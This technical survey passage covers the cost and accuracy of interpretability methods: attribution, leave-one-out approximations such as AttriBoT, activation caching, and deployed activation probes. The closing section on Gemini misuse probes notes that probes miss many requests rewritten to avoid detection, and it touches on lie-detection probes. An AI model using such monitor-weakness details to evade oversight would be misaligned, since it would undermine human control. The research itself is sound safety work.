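The same caution applies to the training results. The team took mistakes that Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with public checkpoints, made after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and followed them through 12 later checkpoints. Relevance changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and dropped again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Later reinforcement learning changed the scores much less, but it mainly targets reasoning, which IFEval hardly tests.

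### Checking the scores

To compare attribution methods, the team masked the highest-scoring input tokens in 60 failures until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. AttnLRP needed 1.7 masked tokens on average, and CP-LRP, which holds attention weights constant, needed 2.0. Both succeeded in every case. An ordinary gradient method needed 3.7 and failed in 3.3% of cases.

This test intervenes on the model and is good evidence that the high-scoring tokens matter. It is weaker evidence that they explain the mistake, because the model only had to stop choosing the wrong token, not produce a correct one. The test also has no comparison with masking randomly chosen tokens, so it doesn't show how easily masking other tokens would have changed the output.

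*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to prefer CP-LRP. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so the result can depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4, the three numbers get 6, 6 and 12 if the model multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Setting any one of them to zero lowers the product by 24. In BERT, an older language model, CP-LRP's scores for film reviews also agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP's did. The Microsoft team found little difference between the two methods and says either would have worked for its purpose.

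### Was computation the limit?

The team concludes that contrastive attribution can be informative for some failures but isn't universally applicable. The search for an alternative token ruled out about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2, and no failures were excluded for lack of time or memory. Computation may have mattered more for the mathematical failures that were included, since tracing individual neurons would produce much larger graphs.

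Even with a clean pair, the team may apply attribution at the wrong token. The team looks for the first token that is visibly wrong, but an earlier token may have led the model to the error. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) found that the token after which a model stops reaching the right answer often differs from the one that people mark as the error.

*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for turning points in a model's answer by generating 64 continuations from each position and counting how many reached the right result. In one competition problem, Qwen3-4B's chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another. The model made its arithmetic error at neither of these tokens. It later wrote "But wait", and its chance of success recovered to 80%. An attribution that started from the arithmetic error would have missed both drops.

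Finding these tokens took 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 answers, or about 2.5 hours per answer, even though Ko and colleagues stopped early on answers that seemed beyond recovery. Attribution on a short input takes seconds once someone has chosen the tokens to compare, so testing that choice properly can take thousands of times as much computation as the attribution.

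## AttriBoT: caching, grouping and smaller models for context attribution

Leave-one-out attribution tests what happens when a passage is missing from the prompt, which relevance scores don't do. However, it needs a separate run for each passage. AttriBoT, which Liu and colleagues released in 2024, reduces this computation in four ways. The first, a key-value cache, leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding. The other three lose some accuracy, and each relies on an assumption that can fail. Together, they made attribution up to 300 times faster for a model with 70 billion parameters.

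### Reusing what the model has already read

Like a patch, a deletion can't change what the model computed for earlier text. Software can therefore cache each token's attention keys and values during the run on the full prompt and reuse those from before the deleted passage. The model has to recompute everything for later tokens, because they may have attended to the deleted text.

With 50 passages, deleting the first means recomputing the other 49, while deleting the last means recomputing none. The average is 24.5, half of the 49 that a run without the cache would process. The cache therefore roughly halves the computation, however many passages there are.

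Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of only 1.6. Part of the gap may be because their calculation ignores the question and the answer, which come after the passages and need recomputing every time. Rounding made the cached scores differ slightly from the exact ones, but nearly all the passages identified as important were the same.

### Three approximations

AttriBoT can first score whole paragraphs by deleting them one at a time, and keep only those with the highest scores. It then joins these paragraphs into a shorter prompt and scores their sentences the same way. This assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. If one sentence supports the answer and another counts against it, the paragraph may score near zero and be discarded, just as opposing components can cancel in the grouped searches tested alongside AtP*.

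AttriBoT can also compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family, by measuring how each deletion changes the probability the small model gives to the large model's answer. This assumes that deletions affect the two models in similar ways.

**A smaller model as a filter.** The small model can also score every passage and discard the lowest, leaving the large model to score the rest. For this to work, the small model only has to rank the important passages fairly high. If it discards an important passage, the large model can't correct the mistake because it never scores that passage.

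Grouping and filtering both compute the final scores on a shortened prompt, which can change the result. Suppose two paragraphs state the same fact. Deleting just one of them has little effect, so AttriBoT may discard both. If it keeps only one, the sentence with the fact can get a high score in the shortened prompt, although its exact score on the full prompt is near zero. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicate text before attribution.

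To compare the savings, take a prompt of 50 passages with 30 tokens each and a model with 70 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter and token, exact leave-one-out takes

2 × 70 billion × 30 × 50 × 49 ≈ 1.03 × 10¹⁶ operations.

This leaves out the question, the answer and the run on the full prompt, which the model needs anyway to write its answer. In the table, grouping uses groups of five and keeps the top fifth of the groups, and the filter keeps the top fifth of the passages.

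| Method | Passages the 70B model processes | Passages an 8B model processes | Operations | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2,450 | 0 | 1.03 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Cache | 1,225 | 0 | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 times |
| Groups | 540 | 0 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 times |
| 8B model as a filter | 90 | 2,450 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 6.6 times |
| 8B model alone | 0 | 2,450 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.75 times |

With groups, the 540 passages processed come from ten runs on 45 passages each and ten runs on nine each. Combining the cache and groups with a 1-billion-parameter model would reduce computation about 500-fold, even after counting the small model's run on the full prompt.

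The computation still grows with the square of the prompt's length, as it does when patching at every position. If the number of groups kept stays fixed, grouping can reduce the computation only by a factor not much larger than the group size, however long the prompt gets.

### Tests on 70-billion-parameter models

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a Wikipedia article, HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles that are mixed with irrelevant ones, and QASPER questions are about research papers. Prompts averaged between 38 and 50 passages, which were sentences in the first two datasets and paragraphs in QASPER.

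Usually only a few passages matter, so the evaluation measured how near the top an approximate method ranked them. A statistical test for outliers identified these passages by their unusually high exact scores. If there are two such passages and a method ranks them first and fourth, the share of important passages is 1 at rank one and 0.5 at rank four, which gives an average precision of 0.75. The mean of this value over all questions is the mean average precision (mAP), which doesn't depend on the size of the scores or the order of the unimportant passages.

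At its fastest, AttriBoT was more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out attribution and 30 times faster than generating the answer, so exact attribution appears to have taken about ten times as long as generation. Generating an answer to a HotpotQA question took 18 GPU-seconds, so attribution at AttriBoT's fastest would take about 0.6 GPU-seconds.

The three approximations gave up different amounts of accuracy on HotpotQA with Llama:

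- **Groups:** the scores of whole paragraphs had a correlation of 0.97 with the sums of their sentences' scores.
- **A smaller model:** the correlation with the 70B model's scores was 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.88 for the 1B model.
- **A filter:** the ten sentences that the 8B model scored highest, out of about 41, included 85% of the important ones. Keeping half of all sentences raised this only to about 90%.

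Despite the high correlations, discarding the half of the sentences that a small model scores lowest can lose one in ten of the important ones. A correlation can be high because both models give the same few sentences very large scores, even if they rank the next most important sentences differently.

AttriBoT also lost only 10% of its mAP at a 300-fold speedup when scored against the sentences that people had marked as important. But this test measures agreement with people, not faithfulness to the model. Liu and colleagues say that accuracy fell less on this test than against the large model's own scores, so the loss relative to exact leave-one-out was presumably greater than 10%.

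For a given amount of computing time, AttriBoT generally ranked passages more accurately than attention weights, gradients or text similarity. The exception was Qwen 2.5 72B, where attention weights did unexpectedly well. AttriBoT also matched ContextCite, a 2024 method that fits a linear model to the effects of random deletions, with orders of magnitude less computation.

### When a small model relies on different passages

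AttriBoT's largest savings depend on small and large models using the same passages, and later studies disagree about how often they do. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared leave-one-out scores across 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models answered true-or-false questions about a text, and the researchers deleted one sentence at a time. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's results explained by the other's. The median r² across pairs was 0.718 for the models' confidence in "true" over "false", but 0.451 for their leave-one-out scores.

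Much of this gap arises because most models choose the correct answer, which makes their confidence look similar. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the figures were 0.498 and 0.428. These results therefore don't support the conclusion that models generally agree on answers but not on reasons. Low agreement on leave-one-out scores is still a problem for stand-in models. Even Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, neighbouring sizes in one family, had an r² of 0.561, equivalent to a correlation of 0.75. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median across all pairs fell to 0.168.

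The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different tasks. A HotpotQA answer often repeats a name or date from one sentence, and any competent model will need that sentence to predict it. A true-or-false judgement can depend on several sentences, so models can more easily rely on different ones.

Another result from Chlenski and colleagues supports this explanation. They used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single segment most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the prompts where its choice was reliable. A small model's ranking therefore deserves more trust when one passage clearly dominates.

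Some models are too small to explain a larger model's behaviour reliably. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) explained text classifications with Kernel SHAP, which estimates each part's contribution from many partly masked copies of the input, and tested whether one model's explanations could predict another's behaviour. Qwen 32B's own explanations predicted its behaviour with 83.15% accuracy and those from Qwen 3B with 80.75%, but accuracy fell to 46.20% with Qwen 1.5B and 26.38% with Qwen 0.5B. Explanations from Llama 8B reached 81.62%, so size mattered more than model family on this task.

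Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that stand-ins from another family were somewhat less accurate, and say that models as small as 0.5 billion parameters can work if they come from the same family as the target model. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found less agreement, even within one family. On two classification tasks, the words that mattered most to Llama-2 70B consistently had low overlap with those that mattered most to its smaller versions. A team that plans to use a small model should compare its results with exact leave-one-out on a sample of the team's own prompts.

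Differences in what the models learned in training could also matter. If a large model has learned a fact, deleting the passage that states it may barely change the answer. A small model that hasn't learned the fact relies on the passage, so the passage gets a high score.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this effect by comparing models before and after fine-tuning on relevant text. For Llama 3 8B, AttriBoT's rankings before and after overlapped by only 0.36, where 1 means identical. The other three methods they tested scored between 0.36 and 0.43. They regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should get credit even if the model already knows its contents. That is reasonable for someone who wants citations, but for someone who wants to know which text changed the response, a low score for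 such a passage is correct and a high score from a small model would be a mistake.

### Interactions between passages

Like single-component patching, even exact leave-one-out misses parts that can replace each other. Detecting such interactions between passages requires running the model with several passages removed at once, and a prompt with 100 passages has 4,950 pairs and even more combinations of three or more. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter, so it can find them with a sparse Fourier transform instead of testing every combination. It still needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five passages among 100.

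Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found the same kind of interactions with about a tenth of the runs. They add the assumption that interactions are hierarchical: if three passages interact, smaller combinations of the same passages usually matter too. When they examined a sentiment classifier and an image-captioning model, over 80% of the expected smaller combinations were also among the most important. ProxySPEX uses this pattern in three steps:

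1. Mask random sets of passages and run the model on each version of the prompt.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it, and they predict the model's output from which passages are present.
3. Extract the interactions from the trees and keep the largest. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tests.

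Decision trees suit this problem because they split on one passage and then another, building larger combinations from smaller ones. They did worse in simulations without a hierarchy.

The tenfold reduction comes from the sentiment and captioning models, where total time fell by less, about three and five times. For question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, Butler and colleagues used between 2*n* log₂ *n* and 8*n* log₂ *n* runs for *n* sentences. For 100 sentences, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, while leave-one-out needs 101. ProxySPEX is therefore much slower than leave-one-out, and the extra runs are worthwhile only if interactions matter. Across four datasets, its predictions of the effects of masking were 15–25% better than those of linear models, which can't represent interactions.

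### Training once, then reading attention

ContextCite's linear model applies to only one prompt, so each new response needs a new set of runs. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influences through agents' conversations, used 64 forward passes over the conversation for each ContextCite call, compared with one pass for attention-based scores.

AT2, the method introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), does most of its computation in advance. It learns a weight for each attention head so that the heads' combined attention to a passage predicts the effect of removing it. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 sets of deletions each, or about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a response took less than half the time of one forward pass on Llama-3.1-8B. Counting training, AT2 breaks even with a method that needs 32 passes per response after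 about 2,000 responses.

AT2 matched methods that run many deletions for each response on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, even though averaging attention across heads worked badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Its weights also worked on datasets other than the one used for training, but they don't seem to work equally well for every architecture. *Jevidence* (2026) reports that AT2's top choice was right only 28–43% of the time on four models with the Gemma architecture. AT2 also learns by blocking attention to parts of the text, which doesn't fully remove their influence in newer Qwen models that use linear attention in some layers. *Jevidence* instead trains attention-based scores on exact leave-one-out results.

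### An error limit that doesn't depend on prompt length

None of these methods guarantees how close its scores are to the exact ones. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved such a guarantee for a method whose number of model evaluations doesn't grow with the number of passages. To keep errors within a multiple of ε with high probability, it needs a number of evaluations proportional to

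√(log(1/ε)) / ε.

Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number, but doubling the number of passages does not change it. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The method models deletion as a gradual change by giving each passage a weight that reduces attention to it from full to none. A single backward pass gives the first-order effect of every weight, as attribution patching does for components. To estimate the curvature and higher-order terms, the method changes many weights together in random directions and measures how the gradient changes. It then computes exact scores for the passages whose estimates are likely to be least accurate.

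The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, a condition known as stability. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B and 12 passages, the terms shrank over the four orders measured. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say exact leave-one-out may be faster for a prompt this short. Each evaluation also requires more computation than an ordinary run, because it includes a backward pass and higher derivatives.

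They calculated the exact effect of the passage containing the answer, then kept that passage in the prompt while estimating the other scores. The test therefore didn't measure how the answer passage interacts with the others. The number of evaluations can stay constant only if stability also holds as prompts grow, which they haven't yet tested on long prompts.

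## Storing activations and reading them from serving software

With most of the methods described so far, researchers run the model again for each study, even if an earlier study used the same model and texts. They can instead run it once over a large collection of text, store its activations, and analyse them as often as they like. A key-value cache also avoids repeated work, but it is usually reused only for a few related prompts rather than across many studies. Stored activations take up a lot of disk space, however, and are hard to collect with the fastest inference software.

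### How much space activations take

Take a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, at two bytes per number. Storing the residual stream after every layer takes

4,096 × 2 × 32 = 262,144 bytes

per token, or about 262 kilobytes. A billion tokens therefore need about 262 terabytes. The text itself takes about four bytes per token, so the activations are some 65,000 times larger.

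| What the researcher stores | Per token | Per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, 32 layers | 1,049 KB | 1,049 TB |
| Residual stream, 32 layers | 262 KB | 262 TB |
| Residual stream, 4 layers | 33 KB | 33 TB |
| Residual stream, 1 layer | 8 KB | 8 TB |
| 50 active features per layer, 32 layers | 6 KB | 6 TB |

The first row assumes four neurons per unit of width. Attention weights take about as much space as neurons if the model has 1,024 heads and the texts are 1,000 tokens long. Each head has a weight for every earlier token, so doubling the text length doubles the space per token.

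Storing fewer layers takes proportionally less space, but researchers have to choose the layers before the run. The developers of vLLM, an open-source inference program, calculate that even four layers of Qwen3-8B take 268 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens, which is too much to send back with an ordinary response.

### Storing features instead

The last row of the table is for storing only learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. Few features are active at any token, so software can store a list of the active ones, using two bytes for each feature's index and two for its strength. A transcoder also learns a dictionary of features, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing a single activation.

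In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) stored transcoder features for 24 million tokens in Gemma-2-2B. This took about 5 GPU-hours and 12 gigabytes per layer, or 500 bytes per token. The full residual stream, which is 2,304 numbers wide in this model, would have taken about 110 gigabytes per layer.

Analysing 1,000 features took another 8 GPU-hours. For each feature, the software picked 100 stored examples with a wide range of activation strengths. It ran the model forwards and backwards on each example to find which earlier tokens and attention heads had caused the feature to activate. It then grouped the examples by cause so a language model could describe each group. Measuring each feature's effect on the next 15 generated tokens added about 12 GPU-hours.

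The cache records where each feature is active but not why, so the analysis still needs new runs. Without the cache, a study of 1,000 features would take 13 GPU-hours instead of 8. The saving grows with the number of separate studies, but analysis soon accounts for most of the GPU time. Gemma-2-2B's transcoders have about 426,000 features across 26 layers, and analysing all of them at this rate would take about 3,400 GPU-hours.

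Some information about a transcoder needs no stored text at all. If attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is

contribution = activation × (output direction of the earlier feature · input direction of the later one).

The part in brackets depends only on the transcoder's weights, so software can compute it once for every pair of features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used such products to describe features without a dataset, but many strong connections were meaningless. For a feature that responds to the word "all", the most strongly connected tokens included "Penh" and "Gaulle". They therefore ran each candidate token through the model and kept those that activated the feature. This method produced descriptions for only 32.7% of Gemma-2-2B's features.

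### Training the dictionary

Features have to be trained before anyone can use them. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. The work used about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations (Google DeepMind, 2024). The computation was roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about a sixth of what it would take to patch every neuron position in Chinchilla 70B for one prompt pair. Training the autoencoders therefore seems worthwhile if many researchers use them.

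Gemma Scope's successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters in total for the project. Dictionaries that span several layers are especially demanding because their size grows with the square of the number of layers, as the technical paper notes (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Computation would grow just as fast, but the software skips inactive features, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The team also shortened training by starting these dictionaries from trained single-layer ones.

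A dictionary doesn't reproduce the model's activations perfectly, which limits circuit faithfulness. Suppose the original model's logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the clean value falls to 2.4 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. Even a circuit with every feature in the dictionary then has a faithfulness of 0.8. Researchers can add the reconstruction error back as a separate component, which restores the model's output but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

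McDougall and colleagues measure this error by the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary fails to explain, and by the increase in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Residual-stream dictionaries left about as much variation unexplained as those for attention and MLP outputs, but they consistently raised the loss more. Even a small error can apparently raise the loss a lot if it affects something later layers use. Allowing more active features reduces the error but makes the lists to store and read longer. McDougall and colleagues also briefly retrained a few dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

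### Why fast inference software gets in the way

Collecting activations for billions of tokens requires inference software such as vLLM or SGLang, whose developers optimise it to serve many requests at once. Several of those optimisations make activations hard to capture:

- **Continuous batching** joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long array, so the software has to work out which activation belongs to which text.
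- **Chunked prefill** splits a long prompt over several forward passes, and its activations arrive in pieces.
- **Tensor parallelism** divides each layer among several chips. At some points in the computation, each chip holds only a partial result.
- **CUDA graphs** record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it with fixed memory addresses. Ordinary Python code can't step in during the replay to decide what to save.

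Inference software also normally discards the intermediate results that a backward pass needs, so attribution patching and related methods can't run on an unmodified production server, even one that exposes activations.

Attention weights are a special case because FlashAttention, the standard fast method, never writes them to the GPU's main memory. It processes the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps only running totals, so a token's final weight is unknown until the last block. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) handles this by exporting only weights above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the first block has two tokens with exponentiated scores of 1 and 3. Their provisional weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the software keeps both. If the next block adds a token with a score of 16, the weights become 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, and the software drops the first. The sum of the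 exponentiated scores can only grow, so a weight that falls below the threshold stays below it, and the software can discard it immediately.

### Three billion tokens from a trillion-parameter model

The interpretability company Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Training required one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which would take almost a year to collect at 100 tokens per second. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company extended SGLang to collect them overnight.

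Goodfire avoided some of the obstacles by preparing all the texts in advance, including the model's responses, so the model only had to process text, not generate it. Processing existing text is much faster per token because the model can handle many tokens at once. CUDA graphs mainly speed up generation, so Goodfire did without them. It also captured the residual stream just after the eight GPUs had combined their partial results, so it didn't have to combine them itself.

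The capture works in three stages:

1. The forward pass copies each activation into a reserved buffer on the GPU, adds a short record to a queue, and carries on.
2. A separate thread waits for the copy to finish and moves it to the computer's main memory.
3. Another thread splits the mixed batches into individual texts, restores each token's position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

The model waits for the disk only if the buffers fill up. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines could finish in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would take close to a week on the same hardware. The compressed activations from just one layer filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

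### Tools for other researchers

vLLM-Lens, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute, makes similar access available without a custom version of the inference software. Users can read the residual stream or add steering vectors to it, and different requests in the same batch can use different operations. It supports models split across GPUs and across machines. In one test, it evaluated three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs.

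In a test that generated 1,000 responses from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model and saved one layer's activations for every token, vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research tool. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without activation saving. Its developers ran the test on the cluster for which they had tuned the plug-in, so other users may see a smaller advantage. The plug-in works only on the residual stream, so it suits probes and steering better than a search for individual attention heads.

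*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that can also capture queries, keys, values and MLP activations. Like Goodfire's system, it copies data to a GPU buffer and exports it separately. The library slowed processing by 0.4–6.8% for batch jobs and by an average of 6% under moderate online traffic. If the model produces activations faster than the connection to main memory can carry them, the user must either let the model slow down or skip some requests.

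Their tests also show that reading an activation can slightly change the model's output. Most capture points in Qwen3-0.6B left the output identical to the last bit. But capturing queries or keys at 16-bit precision made the software store, and therefore round, numbers it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. The resulting differences were small, disappeared at 32-bit precision, and matter mainly to researchers comparing very small effects.

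### Sharing one model

Many researchers lack the hardware to run a large model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes tools that let them share one. A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary PyTorch code, and NNsight records it as a graph of operations to insert into the model. The researcher can run the graph locally or send it to NDIF, a service that keeps large models loaded. NDIF runs the experiment on the servers that host the model and returns only the values the researcher asked to save, which can be as little as one logit difference per prompt.

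Sharing one hosted model among users reduces loading time and idle hardware. On a local machine, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed 6.0 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 seconds to patch a batch of 32 indirect-object prompts. Remote use adds a roughly constant communication delay, but in their tests it was faster overall for models with at least 3 billion parameters. Each experiment leaves the shared model's parameters unchanged, so users don't interfere with one another.

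NNsight can also compute gradients, so it supports attribution patching as well as exact interventions. But NNsight doesn't reduce the number of runs these methods need, and a large sweep on a shared service would compete with other people's experiments.

### A model trained to be cached

Caching works better if the model's design makes the useful information small. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, designed an architecture called PRISM for a different kind of attribution, which asks which training examples led to a prediction. The usual gradient method scores a training example *s* for a prediction *q* as

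score = g_q · H⁻¹g_s,

where *g* is the gradient of the loss on each and *H* is the Hessian of the training loss. In an ordinary model, *g_s* has an entry for every parameter. Storing it for every training example would take far too much space, and recomputing it takes a forward and a backward pass per example.

PRISM adds several thousand learned vectors, called prototypes, after the last layer. At each token, it selects the few prototypes most similar to the final hidden state and rewrites that state as their weighted sum plus a remainder. Training pulls each prototype towards real examples. Attribution considers only changes to the prototypes. A training token affects only the prototypes it activated, so its stored record can hold just their indices and strengths, the correct next token and a summary of the prediction. With 32 active prototypes, the indices and strengths take about 128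 bytes per token.

Ley and colleagues tested this in a model with 124 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. With the records already stored, PRISM scored the training data for a query 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, an established approximation that uses all of the model's parameters. Without the cache, PRISM was only twice as fast as EK-FAC, so nearly all of the speedup comes from storage. The fastest version recovered roughly 80% of the training sequences that PRISM's full calculation ranked in the top 5%.

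That 80% measures agreement with a calculation that leaves out most of the model. PRISM's scores don't include any effect a training example has on the layers before the prototypes. Its rankings overlapped substantially with those from EK-FAC, but EK-FAC is itself an approximation. A stronger test would be to remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model and check whether its predictions change.

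PRISM also performs somewhat worse than an ordinary model. Trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, the 124-million-parameter version had a perplexity of 23.56, compared with 21.45 for a matching ordinary model (lower is better). Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 42.9%, compared with 44.2%. The 1.6-billion-parameter versions of the two models, trained on the same data, had almost equal accuracy. The design works best when developers adopt it before training, so it offers little help with existing models.

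### When stored activations go out of date

A token's stored activations stay correct, apart from rounding, as long as the model's weights and the text up to that token stay the same. Researchers can train any number of new probes or dictionaries on the stored activations. But if a company adds a sentence to the instructions at the start of every conversation, its stored activations no longer match what the model computes, even for identical user messages.

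Fine-tuning also makes stored activations out of date. If it changes only the last ten layers, activations from earlier layers remain valid, but it usually changes every layer. A feature dictionary can remain more useful after fine-tuning than the activations used to train it. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started with the dictionaries for the original models and trained them further on the chat models' own responses. This saves training time but still requires collecting new activations and rechecking the reconstruction error.

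Interventions limit the reuse of stored activations even when nothing else has changed. These activations can supply the replacement values for a patch, but each patch still needs its own run of the model.

Gradients are harder to reuse than activations because each is computed for a particular metric, so a new metric normally requires a new backward pass. Storing gradients for every layer also takes another 262 kilobytes per token in the example above. Researchers can run fewer backward passes by storing the gradients of individual logits and subtracting one from another. Ten stored gradients then cover all 45 pairs of ten candidate answers, provided they come from the same prompt and output position.

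Developers can train a probe on stored activations. But nearly every request in live traffic contains new text, so the probe then has to read activations as the model computes them.

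## Activation probes in deployed language models

Google uses activation probes to detect misuse of Gemini, and Anthropic has run one on a month of live Claude traffic. Probes use little enough compute for production because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. They need no gradient, corrupted prompt or second run. But they only detect a property of a request and don't show what the model did with it.

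### What a probe computes

The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activation *h* at one layer and one token and computes

p = σ(w · h + b).

Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The sigmoid function σ turns *w*·*h* + *b* into a probability *p*, and the service flags the request if *p* is above a chosen threshold. If *h* is (1, 3), *w* is (2, −0.5) and *b* is −1, then *w*·*h* + *b* is −0.5 and *p* is 0.38.

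A linear probe takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation vector *h*. In a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, a probe on one layer needs about 16,000 operations per token, and a probe on all 80 layers needs 1.3 million. The forward pass needs 140 billion operations per token, so probing every layer adds less than 0.001%. Copying the activation out of the model also takes little time. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight.

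*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) found that linear probes can learn from tens to hundreds of labelled examples, depending on the property they detect. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUC by a few hundredths for probes that detect harmful replies, and by up to 0.21 for probes that check whether a model followed an instruction. Small rounding differences between servers seem to matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that developers can train a probe on prompts at one batch size and numerical precision and run it at another.

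Choosing the threshold can take more data than training the probe. If a probe raises no false alarms on *n* harmless examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set no threshold for a dataset with only 23 independent harmless examples, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit on false alarms.

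### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

A probe also has to combine the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Averaging them works badly on long prompts. Suppose 10 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 6, which indicates harm, and the others score −1. The average is −0.93, so the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest single score would catch it, but would also flag a harmless prompt in which one token scores 6 and the rest score −1. Averaging over every window of 10 tokens and taking the highest result avoids both errors here, giving 6 for the harmful prompt and −0.3 for the harmless one.

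Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared designs of this kind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples without long prompts, using activations from a middle layer, and kept the best of 100 training runs for each design. The test prompts came from different sources than the training prompts, and the long harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For comparison, they also instructed Gemini models to classify the prompts.

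| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention within 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
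| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it can still miss a short harmful passage among a million other tokens. Applying the same weighting within short windows largely solved the problem, and Kramár and colleagues selected this design for further tests. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute.

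The overall error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic much more heavily than missed attacks, because attacks are rare. Kramár and colleagues state weights of 50 and 5, but their totals match weights of 50 and 2. With the stated weights, the error would be 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Flash would still have the lower error.

One probe design had an error of 2.50%, higher than those of Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they also write that it outperformed all the language-model classifiers. The selected probe missed 42% of requests rewritten to avoid detection, while Flash missed 21%. The probes were therefore somewhat less accurate than a good language-model classifier, but they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

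### Retraining the last layer

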